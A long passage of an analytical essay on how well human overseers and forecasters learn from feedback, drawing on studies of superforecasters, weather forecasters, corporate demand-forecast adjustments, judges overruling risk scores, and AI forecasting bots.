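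Superforecasters were ahead even before anyone had had much time to revise their forecasts. For forecasts made in the first week of a question, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25, against 0.40 for trained regular teams (on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2). In the last week the scores were 0.07 and 0.16. Superforecasters' scores were 38% lower in the first week and 56% lower in the last, so revising forecasts as news arrived probably explains part of their later lead.

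The 2015 paper attributes the superforecasters' success to their abilities and thinking styles, task skill, motivation and enriched environments, and concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created". That seems right, but nobody knows how large each part was. Measuring each part would have required promoting a random half of the top scorers. The project promoted all of them, so the superforecasters' 33% advantage over trained regular teams in the BIN results combines the effects of selection and everything that happened after promotion.

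Competition may also have given the superforecasters a bias they didn't have before. About ten days before questions closed, they were more biased than regular teams because they put the chance of change too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect, but can't be sure, that they were trying to come first. If a forecaster believes an event has a 5% chance of happening but reports 0.5%, her Brier score is 0.000025 instead of 0.0025 if it doesn't happen, and 0.99 instead of 0.90 if it does. Her expected score is worse, at 0.0495 against 0.0475. But if she does this on ten unrelated questions, there is a 60% chance that none of the events will happen and she will beat a rival who reports 5% on all ten. Someone who cares only about first place might take that risk. A company that ranks its overseers against each other should therefore expect some of them to aim for a high rank rather than an accurate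 forecast.

A company with 20 overseers would also find it hard to copy the promotion scheme, because 2% of 20 is less than one person. It could more realistically promote the best four. The top fifth of a group scores about 1.4 standard deviations above the group's average, and if scores correlate at 0.65 from one period to the next, that lead should shrink to about 0.9. A manager who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that promotion had made the four overseers complacent.

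### Picking accurate people in advance

The alternative to improving forecasters is to choose better ones. Atanasov (2023) reports recent evidence that a crowd's accuracy may depend more on its members' skill than on how their forecasts are combined. To act on this, an employer has to recognise skill before many outcomes are known.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing so, using data from all four seasons of the Good Judgment Project. The figures are average correlations between each indicator and a forecaster's accuracy in a season.

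| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 |
| Size of changes to forecasts (smaller is better) | 0.57 |
| Quality of written explanations, scored by a language model | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 |
| Length of written explanations | 0.30 |

Past accuracy was the best predictor of later accuracy, with similar correlations in all three pairs of seasons (0.72, 0.68 and 0.71). These correlations probably overstate how stable people's judgement is. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered, so the correlations also reflect how consistently people took part. The study also included only people who forecast in two seasons in a row, so the correlations exclude anyone who left after one.

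For the third indicator, the researchers defined sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying a complex situation, and had a language model look for them in forecasters' written explanations. They tested the method on 55,463 forecasts and found that it identified weak forecasters better than strong ones. When they sorted forecasters into nine groups by the quality of their explanations, accuracy rose by 0.24 on their scale between the first group and the third, but by only 0.08 between the seventh and the ninth. The method also worked on a separate set of forecasts, although its correlation with forecasters' accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.46.

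For individual forecasts, human ratings of the explanations had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, against 0.23 for the language model's ratings on the same sample. The human raters strongly preferred long explanations, but length was almost unrelated to the quality of the forecast. A manager who judges overseers' reliability from their notes may well reward the ones who write most.

Earlier, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, had trained models to tell the top forecasters on a public forecasting website from the bottom ones using only their written explanations. The models were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but accuracy fell to about 65% when the researchers included people nearer the middle. Accurate forecasters expressed uncertainty more often and referred more to past events, while weaker ones used more phrases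 such as "it will be".

All these methods predict accuracy, but none measures the direction of a person's errors. They may still help assess the planner's approvals, where she has almost no track record. If she wrote a sentence or two on why she approved the riskier ones, her employer could at least look for signs of careless reasoning before something goes wrong.

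## When feedback can correct a bias

One finance chief answered Duke's survey 44 times and still gave ranges about a third as wide as they should have been. Other people do become better judges with practice. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, can often tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive. The finance chief and the nurses all have years of practice, so the difference probably lies in the task and in what people find out about their judgements.

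### Kind and wicked learning environments

Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment kind if people get accurate and timely feedback on their judgements, and wicked if they don't. Learning in a wicked environment can be worse than learning nothing, because misleading feedback makes people more confident in a wrong belief. His most compelling example, according to Kahneman and Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), is an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. More experience would only have given him more apparent evidence that his intuition was right.

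An overseer's forecast can also affect the outcome in ways that seem to confirm it. If the garden-furniture planner raises the forecast for chairs and the company then advertises heavily to clear the extra stock, sales will rise and her forecast will look better than it was.

Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other experts who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In their view, people develop reliable intuition only if the task is regular, meaning that recognisable clues have a stable relationship to what happens next. People also need long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A regular task can still involve a lot of chance. Poker players don't know the next card, but good bets pay off over many hands. Practice teaches people almost nothing about how to predict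 future share prices or distant political events.

The same person can have these conditions in one part of a job and lack them in another. Weather forecasters are better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at forecasting hail. Auditors who are good at checking accounts may be poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that such uneven expertise is normal and that it makes people overconfident when they move from a task they have mastered to one they haven't. The planner's good sales forecasts, for example, might lead her to trust her reading of database commands too much.

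These are conditions for skill, and people can lack skill without being biased. The finance chiefs, for example, could have been well calibrated about an unpredictable market if they had given wide enough ranges. But an unpredictable task does make bias harder to notice, because some people will succeed by luck and mistake it for skill.

### Why weather forecasters do well

Meteorology comes close to the ideal. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service have attached probabilities to their rain forecasts since 1965 and learn within about a day whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, asked four experienced forecasters in Denver to predict high and low temperatures over several months. Two of them gave one range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the temperature and another they thought had a 75% chance. Over 132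 forecasts, the ranges contained the temperature 45% and 73% of the time, respectively. The finance chiefs' 80% ranges contained the outcome only 36% of the time.

The four Denver forecasters showed little bias in their best guesses, which were too low by less than half a degree Fahrenheit on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, again concluded that weather forecasters can state reliable probabilities. In these data, according to Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters had given a 90% chance of rain.

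Larrick and Feiler attribute weather forecasters' accuracy to daily practice, quick and clear outcomes, and reliable clues such as changes in air pressure. Clinical psychologists, who may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was right, do little better than novices. The explanation is plausible, but the weather studies don't prove that practice made the forecasters accurate. The four in Denver were already experienced when the experiment began, so badly calibrated colleagues may have left earlier or never been hired.

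Learning the outcomes quickly also didn't prevent bias at the Weather Channel, a large US provider of forecasts. Two engineers, Bickel and Kim, checked its rain forecasts for 42 places over 14 months and found that it overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. In forecasts for the next few days, probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% or above 90% were not. The company's forecasting procedure can explain this pattern. A forecaster who has to follow a biased procedure can't remove the bias, however much feedback she gets.

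The planner's two tasks differ from rain forecasting in different ways.

| | Rain tomorrow | Chairs sold in May | An agent's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable clues | Many | Some | Some, but they may change with each version |
| Judgements a year | Hundreds | A few hundred | Thousands |
| Time until the outcome | About a day | Weeks | Months, or never |
| Clarity of the outcome | Clear | Clear unless the chairs sell out | Often unclear |
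| Missing outcomes | None | Demand beyond the stock | Everything she blocks, and harm that nobody notices |

### Single outcomes and tallies

People can fail to notice overconfidence even when they learn every outcome promptly. Suppose an overseer gives an 80% chance to predictions that come true 70% of the time. After ten predictions, she will typically have seen seven come true instead of eight, which looks like bad luck. After 200, about 140 will have come true instead of 160. Chance would very rarely produce such a large gap, but she will notice it only if somebody has kept count.

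In the first of two experiments in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered general-knowledge questions and stated how likely they were to be right. They did this in 11 sessions of 200 questions each and received detailed feedback on their calibration after every session. They learned a considerable amount, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

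This doesn't fit well with the idea that overconfidence gradually fades with repetition. It seems more likely that people needed to find out once that, say, they were right only 75% of the time when they said 90%, and then adjusted their estimates. Tournament forecasters also gained more from an hour of training, which included a similar exercise, than from years of practice. The finance chiefs made one forecast a quarter, so they would have needed years to collect a useful tally. Because the tasks were so different, this is only indirect evidence that tallies help.

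The laboratory training transferred only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks, so an employer who trained everyone would train some people who didn't need it. *Developing expert political judgment* adds that much of the earlier research on improving judgement relied on students with little reason to master the task, which makes it a doubtful guide to working overseers.

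A tally may not persuade people either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure about each new candidate. The feedback would have worked if he had treated the statistics as a reason to doubt his next assessment.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a person who knows the outcomes of all earlier events should always expect to be calibrated. Without those outcomes, she should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards the events as independent.

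Suppose the planner thinks an agent is equally likely to make no mistakes or to get 4% of its commands wrong. Her probability that any one command is faulty is then 2%. If she never sees an outcome, she will forecast 2% for each of a thousand commands, even though she knows that 2% is either too high or too low. If she sees the outcomes, her estimate will move towards the true rate. An AI system's mistakes are often related in this way, because one flaw can affect every command of a certain type. Seeing outcomes therefore matters more to its overseer than it would if the mistakes were unrelated.

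Kadane and Lichtenstein also suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced", although Lichtenstein had run the training experiments two years earlier. For overseers, the two positions are fairly compatible, because training can correct a habit of overstating probabilities, but the planner can't learn from it which type of agent she has.

### Blocked actions have no outcome

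An overseer's decisions determine which outcomes she sees. When she blocks a command, she usually can't find out what it would have done. Hogarth notes that taking one action can prevent people from learning how the alternatives would have turned out. Larrick and Feiler give the example of managers, who see how the people they hire perform but not how rejected candidates would have performed.

Suppose a manager hires only graduates of one university, and 70% of them do well. She may take this as proof that her rule works, but perhaps 70% of the applicants she rejected would have done well too. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only the accepted cases get a label such as "good" or "bad".

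The planner sees outcomes only for the commands she approves. Suppose she blocks ten commands in a month, and eight of them were harmless. These eight mistakes cause some delay, and a colleague may complain, but she can't tell from either whether a command was safe. If she approves one command that deletes the wrong files, she may hear about it for weeks. If she learned only from confirmed mistakes, she would learn to block more, even if she already blocks too much. And if she starts blocking every command that uses a faulty tool, she won't discover that its developer has fixed it.

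Sales forecasts have a milder version of this problem, because a company can't sell chairs it doesn't have. Suppose monthly demand is equally likely to be 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 chairs, an average of 1,200, and the company stocks 1,200. Sales will be 1,000, 1,200 or 1,200, an average of 1,133. If a planner orders 1,133 next time, average sales fall to 1,089, and if she then orders 1,089, they fall to 1,059. Larrick and Feiler report that people underestimate demand for this reason even when they know the basics of supply chain management and have an incentive to be accurate.

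The garden-furniture planner usually orders too much, and when 150 chairs are left over, she knows exactly what demand was. Sales figures are therefore better at correcting forecasts that are too high than forecasts that are too low.

### Rare harm gives few lessons

Most of what AI systems propose is harmless, so overseers get little feedback to learn from. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 actions a week, and 1 in 200 is harmful. In a year she will review 5,200 actions, 26 of them harmful. If she misses half of the harmful ones, 13 get through. If a fifth of those are later discovered, she will receive an average of 2.6 corrections a year, or one for every 2,000 reviews.

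If she also approves every harmless action, 99.95% of her approvals will seem right to her, even though she misses half of what the company hired her to catch. A rain forecaster who was wrong about half of the wet days would find out within a few weeks.

Three corrections a year are also too few to show whether she has improved. Even if she has learned nothing, she will by luck hear of one mistake or none in about a quarter of years, which her employer could easily mistake for learning. If she has learned to miss only a quarter of the harmful actions instead of half, she will still hear of three or more mistakes in one year out of seven.

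Loan officers have a similar problem, since few borrowers default. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms should replace human judgement in that job because they pick up weak clues and apply them consistently. Replacing the overseer with a second algorithm wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Kahneman and Klein also say that people would have to supervise that algorithm.

### How people read their own record

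People who receive corrections may still draw the wrong conclusion. *Learning to Be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001) models traders who take credit for wins but not blame for losses, a tendency psychologists call self-attribution bias.

This can turn practice into overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster, like the trader in the earlier example, starts out thinking she is equally likely to be good (right 60% of the time) or poor (right 40%). Each success multiplies the odds that she is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. She is in fact poor, and after 40 forecasts she has been right 16 times and wrong 24 times. She should conclude that there is only a 4% chance that she is good.

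If she dismisses half of her failures as bad luck, she counts 16 successes and 12 failures and concludes that the chance is 84%. After her first ten forecasts, four right and six wrong, the same habit would have led her to estimate 60%, so she has become more mistaken with practice. A weaker habit slows learning without reversing it. If she dismisses only a quarter of her failures, her estimate after 40 forecasts is 31%, which is too high but has moved in the right direction.

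Overseers may find it even easier than traders to excuse their failures, because they can blame the machine. If the planner approves a command that causes damage, she can say that the agent described it misleadingly, and if she stops a command, she can credit her own vigilance. She may also forget some of her mistakes, as the shop managers did with their poor rankings.

Someone who counts every result fairly can still go wrong if those results are a biased sample. Investors who sell their winners and keep their losers have this problem, and the 2021 draft of *Disposed to Be Overconfident* describes an experiment that isolates it. The researchers asked 301 people to pick shares, some with a 60% chance of rising in each period and the rest with a 40% chance. After each of five periods, a computer sold one of each participant's shares, and everyone played two rounds. For some participants, chosen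 at random, it sold a winner whenever there was one, and for the others it sold a loser. Participants could see the prices of all their shares, including the unsold ones.

Both groups made an average profit of about $18 and picked an average of 5.8 good shares out of 18. But people whose winners the computer had sold thought they had picked 7.8 good shares, compared with 6.9 in the other group. They also gave themselves a 59% chance of finishing in the top half if they played again, compared with 47% in the other group. Assignment was random, so the difference must come from which shares the computer sold. The task was short, and the researchers didn't pay people for accurate answers about their own ability, so the effect might be smaller among people with more at stake.

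The paper also models investors who judge their ability by how many of their sales were gains. With the chances used in the forecaster example, someone who makes a gain on eight of ten sales would conclude that she has a 92% chance of being good, whatever has happened to the shares she kept. In simulations of investors who sell a winner whenever they have one, good investors become overconfident at first and then realistic, because their belief that they are good is true. Poor investors become more overconfident with experience, although the increase levels off.

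An overseer who decides when to close a case can distort her record in the same way. Suppose the planner counts a forecast as a success when the chairs have sold, but leaves the case open when they haven't, because they might sell next spring. Her closed cases will then be mostly successes. Her employer can prevent this by setting a date in advance for comparing each forecast with sales.

### When the AI changes

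Kahneman and Klein's first condition requires stable relationships between clues and outcomes. An update to an AI system can suddenly change those relationships, so what forecasters learned from earlier feedback may no longer be useful.

Suppose the forecasting software has predicted sales 3% too low for two years, and the planner has learned to add 3%. Then an update removes the error, so her correction, which had been right, becomes a bias of +3%. If she estimates the software's error by averaging everything she has seen, she will still add 2.4% six months after the update, because 24 of her 30 months come from the old version. A colleague who joined on the day of the update will add nothing. In this case the more experienced planner is more biased, although she drew the right lesson from the evidence she had.

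The effect on approvals is worse because corrections are rare. If the company replaces its agent three times a year, a reviewer who hears of 2.6 mistakes a year will hear of fewer than one per version on average. She might learn that the agent confuses two similarly named folders, and then the next version might handle folders correctly but make mistakes with dates.

An overseer's knowledge of consequences should hold up better after an update than her knowledge of the agent's habits. Deleting the only copy of the order records, for example, is dangerous whichever agent proposes it. For the planner, database expertise may therefore be more useful than another year of watching the same agent.

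### Making the feedback kinder

Employers can change some of these conditions. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon, applies Hogarth's idea to the safety of computer systems and argues that engineers must build kind ones. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game?* reports that Hogarth's advice to people in wicked environments includes seeking feedback through "intelligent sampling of outcomes".

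Randomly sampling approvals would be inefficient for the reviewer with 5,200 cases a year. Only about 13 of her approvals are harmful, so a colleague who rechecked 500 of them would find about one harmful case. Checking everything she blocked would take less work, because she blocks far fewer cases than she approves, and it would show her the outcomes she otherwise never sees.

Larrick and Feiler describe how other professions prepare for rare events. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and people in other fields study unusual cases in detail. An employer could similarly add two simulated harmful actions to the reviewer's queue each week and tell her straight away whether she caught them. If she missed half, she would receive 52 corrections a year, twenty times as many as before.

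Larrick and Feiler also stress that people can learn from others' experience as well as their own. If 20 reviewers each hear of 2.6 mistakes a year, a shared log would let everyone learn from all 52. Even with three versions of the agent a year, that makes about 17 mistakes per version. The test actions would need to resemble the current version's mistakes, though, since the 1980 calibration training carried over poorly to other tasks.

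## Forecasters who adjust or override computer forecasts

The planner has a better chance to learn from feedback when she adjusts sales forecasts than when she does her other task. If experience reduces bias in any overseer, it should do so in people who adjust computer forecasts for a living. Researchers have collected thousands of these adjustments.

### How to score an adjustment

To judge an adjustment, one has to know how wrong the software would have been if the person had left its forecast alone. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, use this score:

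score = 100 × (|adjusted forecast − sales| − |software's forecast − sales|) / sales

The vertical bars mean the size of the gap, regardless of direction. A negative score means the adjustment helped. Dividing by sales allows comparison between a product that sells in thousands and one that sells in dozens.

Here are four of the planner's adjustments in one month:

| Product | Software's forecast | Planner's forecast | Sold | Software's error | Planner's error | Score |
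|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,250 | 50 | 100 | +4.0 |
| Benches | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | +8.6 |
| Tables | 500 | 450 | 400 | 100 | 50 | −12.5 |
| Parasols | 300 | 270 | 250 | 50 | 20 | −12.0 |

The forecaster was right to raise the forecast for chairs, but she made it worse by adding 150 when 50 would have been enough. A change in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the size of the software's error. The numbers for benches come from *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), which uses them to illustrate a change in the wrong direction. Such a change always makes a forecast worse.

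The planner's average score is −3.0, so her changes helped overall. If she had never raised a forecast, it would have been −6.1. All four of her forecasts were too high, including the two she lowered, which the score, like other measures of accuracy, can't show.

### Sixty thousand forecasts from four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known study of adjustments to computer forecasts. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Small adjustments often made forecasts worse, and raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

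In the 2006 working paper on the same companies, managers adjusted 63% of forecasts at the drug company, 92% at the food company and 61% at the maker of cleaning products. The retailer's staff adjusted only 14% in one product group and 8% in another, probably because four people had to handle more than 26,000 forecasts a week. The table shows the results for the three manufacturers.

| | Forecasts that managers raised | Forecasts that managers lowered |
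|---|---|---|
| Number | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Average error before the change | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Typical (median) forecast before | 9.8% too low | 14.0% too high |
| Typical (median) forecast after | 9.4% too high | 2.2% too low |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% |

Managers were fairly good at choosing which forecasts to change, since the ones they raised had typically been too low and the ones they lowered too high. Their reductions removed most of the bias, but their increases turned forecasts that were too low into forecasts that were too high by almost as much. The median error of the raised forecasts still fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of increases that were far too large caused most of the new bias.

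Fildes and Goodwin (2007) reported an average gain of 3.6 percentage points from adjusting forecasts at the companies other than the retailer, and estimated that the gain would have been more than 20 points if those companies had banned upward adjustments. However, the 20-point figure matches the average gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the gain from such a ban would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what the managers achieved.

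Managers changed some forecasts without much reason. The smaller half of the manufacturers' increases were in the right direction only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger half. This is probably because people make large changes only when they have good information. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, before everyone gets tired.

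When the retailer's forecasters raised the software's forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But they were often choosing how much stock to hold, rather than predicting sales. If the software predicted 500 units, they might enter 550 to have enough for all but the busiest weeks. Like the stock analysts' optimism, this bias was deliberate, so practice would not remove it. Recording the expected sales and the safety margin separately would remove it, but the company had never defined whether its "forecasts" should include the margin.

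### Whether the adjusters learned

Forecasters who learn from their mistakes should adjust better after a bad one. *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* (Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, 2016) studies how forecasters behave after a "big loss", an adjustment that makes a forecast significantly less accurate than the software's. The idea comes from research on poker players and sports gamblers, who change how they play after winning or losing a lot at once. But a change in behaviour is not necessarily learning. If a planner raises the forecast for chairs too much and then adjusts nothing for a month, she has learned from the mistake only if her later increases are more accurate.

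The 2006 data allow a simple test of whether managers learn from recent mistakes. At the manufacturers, 31.6% of all adjustments were in the wrong direction, compared with 33.0% of those made in the month after a wrong-direction adjustment. For increases alone, the corresponding shares were 34.4% and 43.3%. Managers who had just been wrong were no more likely to be right the next time. Some products are harder to forecast than others, which would make mistakes cluster even if people were learning a little, but there is no sign of a quick correction.

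Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, describe the drug company's forecasting over a longer period. They first visited its British subsidiary in 2004, when it had been using its forecasting software for seven years. Managers spent about 80 hours a month in 17 review meetings, where they looked for a reason behind almost every recent movement in sales. They adjusted 62.3% of the forecasts they reviewed, but only about half of the changes helped. Raising forecasts increased the error by about 11%, and lowering them reduced it by about 20%.

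Before the meetings, the managers had often replaced the software's automatic forecasts with their own by changing how much sales history it used or by dragging a trend line with a mouse. The resulting forecasts had a median error of 14.5%. Fildes and Goodwin estimated that the automatic forecasts would have had a median error of 14.8%, so these changes had barely improved accuracy.

They had to estimate this figure with other software because the company had not kept the automatic forecasts. Every month the managers could see how far their final forecast was from actual sales, but nobody could see whether the software would have been closer. The managers therefore got feedback on their forecasts but not on their adjustments. A final forecast could be 5% off because a manager had improved a software forecast that was 20% off, or because she had changed one that was exactly right.

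People at the company also had reasons not to examine how they made forecasts. Product managers gained prestige by showing at the meetings how well they knew their markets, and adjusting the figures let them push forecasts in directions that suited them. Nobody questioned the basic process, even though the company was running a project to improve its forecasting at the time and two of the managers had qualifications in a statistical approach to quality control.

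When Fildes and Goodwin went back 14 years later, the process had changed, on the parent company's initiative rather than the local managers'. The parent company had set up a central forecasting team in 2011 and later introduced the same software in every region, and the old system went out of use in 2015. Staff could still adjust the new system's forecasts. One manager thought average errors had fallen by about seven percentage points but had no data to confirm it.

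This is good evidence that a company can keep making the same kind of adjustments for years without noticing that half of them don't help. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because the researchers did not score a second set of adjustments after they returned, and some of the staff had probably changed by then. It also comes from only one company, although Fildes and Goodwin had seen similar behaviour in several others.

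The managers might not have improved even if they had known their scores. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept making needless adjustments although a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Combining scores with training may work better, as it did in the forecasting tournament.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

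Company forecasters change a number, but in many jobs a person accepts or overrules a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18% of 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

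Judges may overrule an algorithm because they are more lenient or stricter than its designers, which isn't an error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. Suppose also that only 11 would have done so if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge's choices would then have raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points, from 13.75% to 16.25%.

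Nobody knows what the defendants whom the judge detained would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. The researchers got around it because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. Some judges released almost everybody with low scores, so their cases show how often such defendants misbehave when free. For groups in which no judge released everyone, the researchers estimated the rate by extending the trend across stricter and more lenient judges.

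The researchers found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a simple points system, and the other 10% did better. On average, judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure has a standard error of 14 points. When the researchers compared the judges with a more sophisticated machine learning model, 95% did worse.

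The difference in years of experience between the good judges and the others was not statistically significant. The good judges also overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did. The only characteristic that predicted performance was a background in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With only 62 judges, the study could have missed a modest effect of experience. It also compared veterans with novices at a single point in time, so it can't show whether individual judges improved.

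Angelova and colleagues did compare the first and second halves of each judge's cases. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half was on average 0.69 points above it in the second. The margin of error is wide enough to include no change. If judges' skill is this stable, a court would probably gain more by identifying which judges should be free to overrule the algorithm than by waiting for the others to improve.

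The better judges seem to have been better at using information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They also reacted more to dramatic events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. Such a case gives a judge very little information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person who was arrested.

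One shocking outcome had a strong, mistaken and temporary effect on the weaker judges. An overseer who hears only about disasters might similarly become stricter for a week after each one.

Public pressure doesn't help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They returned to their old habits soon after the vote, and misconduct had barely changed.

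### Giving up on an algorithm that makes mistakes

Some people overrule an algorithm because they have seen it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and the drug company's managers showed signs of it. The managers sometimes knew about an event that was missing from the software's data, such as a coming contract, and saw its forecasts miss the resulting jump in sales. Fildes and Goodwin think these failures made managers distrust the software in other months too, when its errors were due to chance and nobody could have done better.

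Prahl and Van Swol (2017) suggest that people are shocked when an algorithm makes mistakes because they expect it to be perfect, while they expect other people to make mistakes. In an experiment by Önkal and colleagues (2009), participants changed a forecast more when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert, although the forecasts were identical.

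In 2018, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. An employer might therefore let the planner change each forecast by up to 5%. In the table of garden furniture, this would make her changes less harmful for chairs and benches, but also less helpful for tables and parasols. Her average error would be 10.5% of sales, compared with 10.1% if she could change forecasts freely and 13.1% for the software alone. Limiting only her increases would work better, because her bias does the most harm there.

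People can also learn how far to trust a machine by using it many times. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever. For each patient, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. Everyone used two versions of the AI, one trained on a balanced set of patients and the other on a set with too many dengue cases, so it suggested dengue too often.

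With the balanced version, participants got better over time at accepting the AI's advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The skewed version disrupted this learning and reinforced people's tendency to ignore how common each disease is. The study was small and the participants were not doctors, so the effects in a real clinic may differ. But it suggests that what people learn from working with a machine depends on the machine's biases. If the planner's software tends to predict too many sales in spring, working with it for a year might strengthen her optimism about spring.

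### When the software forecasts as well as people do

The companies in the 2009 study used fairly simple statistical software, which didn't account for promotions or competitors. Today's AI systems can read the news and reason about it, and they have improved quickly. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the same questions about world events. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

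*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals for each season. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

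For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals' probability for what happened. If the bots gave that outcome 50%, a score of −20 means the professionals gave it about 61%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 50.1%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one 93.5% of the time.

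Individually, the best people were still ahead in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), drew a similar conclusion from its own benchmark. The forecaster de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people, and now thinks that it is close. (He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.)

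If a person and a machine are equally accurate, replacing the machine's forecast with the person's doesn't improve accuracy on average. Combining the two can still help, because they don't make exactly the same mistakes. For example, if a planner's errors and the software's both average zero with a standard deviation of 10, each has a mean squared error of 100. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.8, because both rely on the same sales history, the average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of (100 + 100 + 2 × 80) / 4 = 90. If the planner's forecasts are instead 3 too high on average, her mean squared error rises to 109, but that of the combined forecast rises only to 92.25, because averaging halves her bias.

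This benefit disappears if the software keeps improving. If the standard deviation of the software's errors falls to 6 and the correlation stays the same, the average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of 58, against 36 for the software alone. Giving some weight to the planner's forecast helps only if the correlation between their errors is lower than the software's standard deviation divided by hers. When the two are equally accurate, that ratio is 1, so her forecast can nearly always improve the result. Here the ratio is 0.6, which is below the correlation of 0.8, so the company should ignore her forecast unless she knows something specific that the software doesn't, such as that a large customer has just cancelled an order.

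Most overseers are also not professional forecasters like those Metaculus chose for their skill. An ordinary planner's overrides may already be well past the point of helping on average. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters would have scored better by copying the market price they had seen for each question, and that none demonstrably beat it. These forecasters were departing from a market's estimate rather than an algorithm's, but they faced the same problem of deciding when to depart from a good forecast.

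Forecasters also find it harder to learn from experience when to override software that is about as accurate as they are. In the spring, the gap between the two teams on 99 questions had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Metaculus would have needed about 1,300 questions to measure the gap to within one point. A planner who adjusts a few hundred forecasts a year would need several years to find out whether a small difference between her accuracy and the software's is real.

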